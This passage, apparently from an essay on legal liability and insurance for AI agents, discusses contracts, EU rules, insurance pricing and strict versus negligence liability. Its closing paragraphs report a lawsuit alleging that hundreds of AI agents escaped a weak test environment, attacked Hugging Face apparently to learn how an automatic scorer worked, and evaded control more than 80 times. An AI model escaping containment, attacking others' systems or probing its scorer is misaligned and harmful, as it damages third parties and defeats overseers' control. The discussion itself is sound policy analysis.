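Companies that sell agents to their own customers can write similar terms. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its agent. But a seller cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. The airline's contract with its developer also does not reduce what the airline owes passengers.

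A small deployer has little chance of negotiating a higher limit with a leading developer. It may do better to ask for notice of model changes, access to logs and help with investigations, which cost the developer less. EU law supports part of this. Under the amended AI Act, if a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must tell that firm about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". The original company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty also covers only known failures, so it gives a developer no reason to look for new ones.

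### Insurance without a loss history

Insurers have begun to exclude AI errors from ordinary liability insurance, which deployers may assume covers them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. It would apply to almost any claim arising from the use of AI.

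Other companies sell the missing cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover for errors by chatbots and other AI tools, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London.

Car insurers set prices from millions of past claims. AI insurers have few, so they test the system and base the price partly on the results. A policy might record that an assistant answers 95 per cent of test questions correctly and pay for losses if the figure falls to 85 per cent. Such a policy would cover losses from an update that made the assistant less accurate, but not losses from the wrong answers it gives at its usual accuracy.

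Tests reveal little about rare errors, so they leave a wide range of possible insurance prices. As calculated earlier, 15,000 trials of the airline's riskiest cases without a severe error rule out only rates above about one a month. If each error costs $500,000, expected losses could be as high as $6 million a year, but they would be only $100,000 a year if the true rate were one error every five years. An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payout. It can also require the airline to limit how many bookings the assistant may cancel in a day, which makes the cost of a single error easier to predict.

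Insurers also have to consider that many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $500,000. If the losses are independent, it will pay about ten claims a year, or $5 million, and almost never more than 20. If one faulty model update causes all the losses, it will pay nothing in most years and $500 million in about one year in a hundred. The average is the same, but a small insurer would not survive the bad year. Insurers could reduce this risk by limiting how many customers they cover on any one model, though there are only a few leading models.

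### Would strict liability lead to better understanding?

Supporters of strict liability argue that developers will do more to understand their models if they have to pay for errors that nobody can explain. Suppose a model's errors cost its users €1 million a year, and research costing €300,000 would halve that. Under negligence law, a court might decide that reasonable care does not require such research. The developer would then pay nothing for the errors, whether or not it did the research. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for every error, so spending €300,000 on the research would reduce its liability by €500,000 a year.

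Negligence law can reward ignorance, because a developer that studies its model and finds a dangerous tendency creates evidence that it could have foreseen the harm. Ignorance gives a developer much less protection under strict liability.

Opponents object that some errors cannot be prevented, however much a developer spends. If the research in the example reduced losses by only 10 per cent, it would save €100,000 but cost three times that amount. The developer would pay for the errors, raise its prices or withdraw the product. Users could then lose a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. Its competitors, such as human clerks, do not face strict liability.

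The argument about incentives seems right, but it supports investment in safety more clearly than investment in understanding. In Anna's case, the cheapest way for the seller to avoid paying is to keep deleted files for a month. Strict liability would probably lead to more such delays, limits and tests long before it led anyone to explain a model's weights. Users would still benefit. Developers might spend more on explanation where these controls don't work, such as when a believable false answer injures someone.

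California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, filed on 16 November 2026, could show how courts decide what a developer should have foreseen. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

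Much depends on how precisely a company has to foresee the harm. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, the motive METR's investigators inferred. It was much easier to predict that agents with strong hacking skills might break out of a weak test environment and damage someone's systems. In negligence law, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. If the court takes a similar approach here, the agents' unexplained motive will not help OpenAI much. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade according to the complaint, would count against it.

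The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents. An incident count is not a failure rate, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not. It would be unfortunate if a high count alone became proof of carelessness. If the state can prove that OpenAI withheld details, that is harder to defend than a high count.

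The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.
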